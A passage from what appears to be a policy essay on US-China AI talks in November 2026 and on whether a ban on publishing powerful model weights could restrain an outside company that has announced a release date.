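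Weight releases came closest to the agenda on 10 November, when Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). "Release" could mean launching a hosted model as well as publishing weights. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

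Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard together against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent afterwards described only one new agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The public accounts of the two summits mention no limit on publishing weights.

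An incident channel is a modest start, but it has a precedent in the emergency hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in June 1963, five weeks before they settled the text of the PTBT. Gilad Abiri (2026), in a comment for the Chinese news site Caixin, argues that because the AI channel helps only after something has gone wrong, the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Exchanging test methods would be a practical way to begin that discussion, because it reveals little about anyone's models and an agreement on releases would need shared tests anyway.

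The politics are less promising. In September, Bessent told Congress that America needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). According to People's Daily Online (2026, *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*), the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems shortly before a Chinese technology summit in November. The order protects the agencies' data but leaves DeepSeek's published weights available to everyone else.

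### An outsider is about to publish

Suppose the United States, China and all their developers have agreed not to publish models above a certain level of hacking ability. A company in a country that has not joined is seven months behind the best closed models. It launches a model that exceeds the limit, hosts it on its own servers, and promises to publish the weights in 12 days, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

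A ban on publishing weights gives warning because the act is visible, and everyone knows who is about to publish, what and when. But the ban doesn't apply to the company about to publish, because that company has promised nothing.

The company says its model will help small hospitals and banks defend themselves. The members can answer part of this argument by offering those users cheap hosted access to better models. But hosted access doesn't help a bank that refuses to send its data abroad, and it gives the company no reason to withhold its weights, since the company wants users of its own.

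Members' testers can start work on the hosted version the same day, but they need a private copy to train it for harmful tasks, so they ask the company for one. The company would lose little by agreeing, since it plans to release the weights to everyone within two weeks, but it has no obligation to agree, and a bad result would embarrass it. If it refuses, testers and criminals will learn at the same time what the model can be trained to do. No one outside the company knows how many customers already hold copies.

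The draft superintelligence treaty would deny AI chips to countries that don't join. That might have prevented this model from being trained if the members had begun two years earlier. But the training is now over, and publishing the weights takes no AI chips. The large hosting websites could refuse to carry them, but the company can put them on its own site or on BitTorrent.

The remaining option is to persuade the company. South Africa in 1977 and India in 1995 were still undecided when they came under outside pressure, but this company has already announced a date, and its customers and investors expect the weights. It might accept a few weeks' delay to let software makers repair the flaws its model can find, as Z.ai did voluntarily. It would probably agree to more only if someone compensated it for the lost business or its own government intervened. Washington and Beijing could use their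 incident channel to coordinate an approach to that government, though nothing they have said so far suggests that a planned release would count as an incident.

If the company publishes on the twelfth day, the agreement has still delayed the release. Without the members' restraint, a Chinese developer might have released a similar model four months earlier, when it was three months behind the closed ones. A hospital network that fixes half of its remaining flaws every six months, starting when the closed models first found them, would have 71% of them left after three months and 45% after seven. Once the company publishes, the members' own developers may publish models of the same ability, and the limit holds back only stronger ones.
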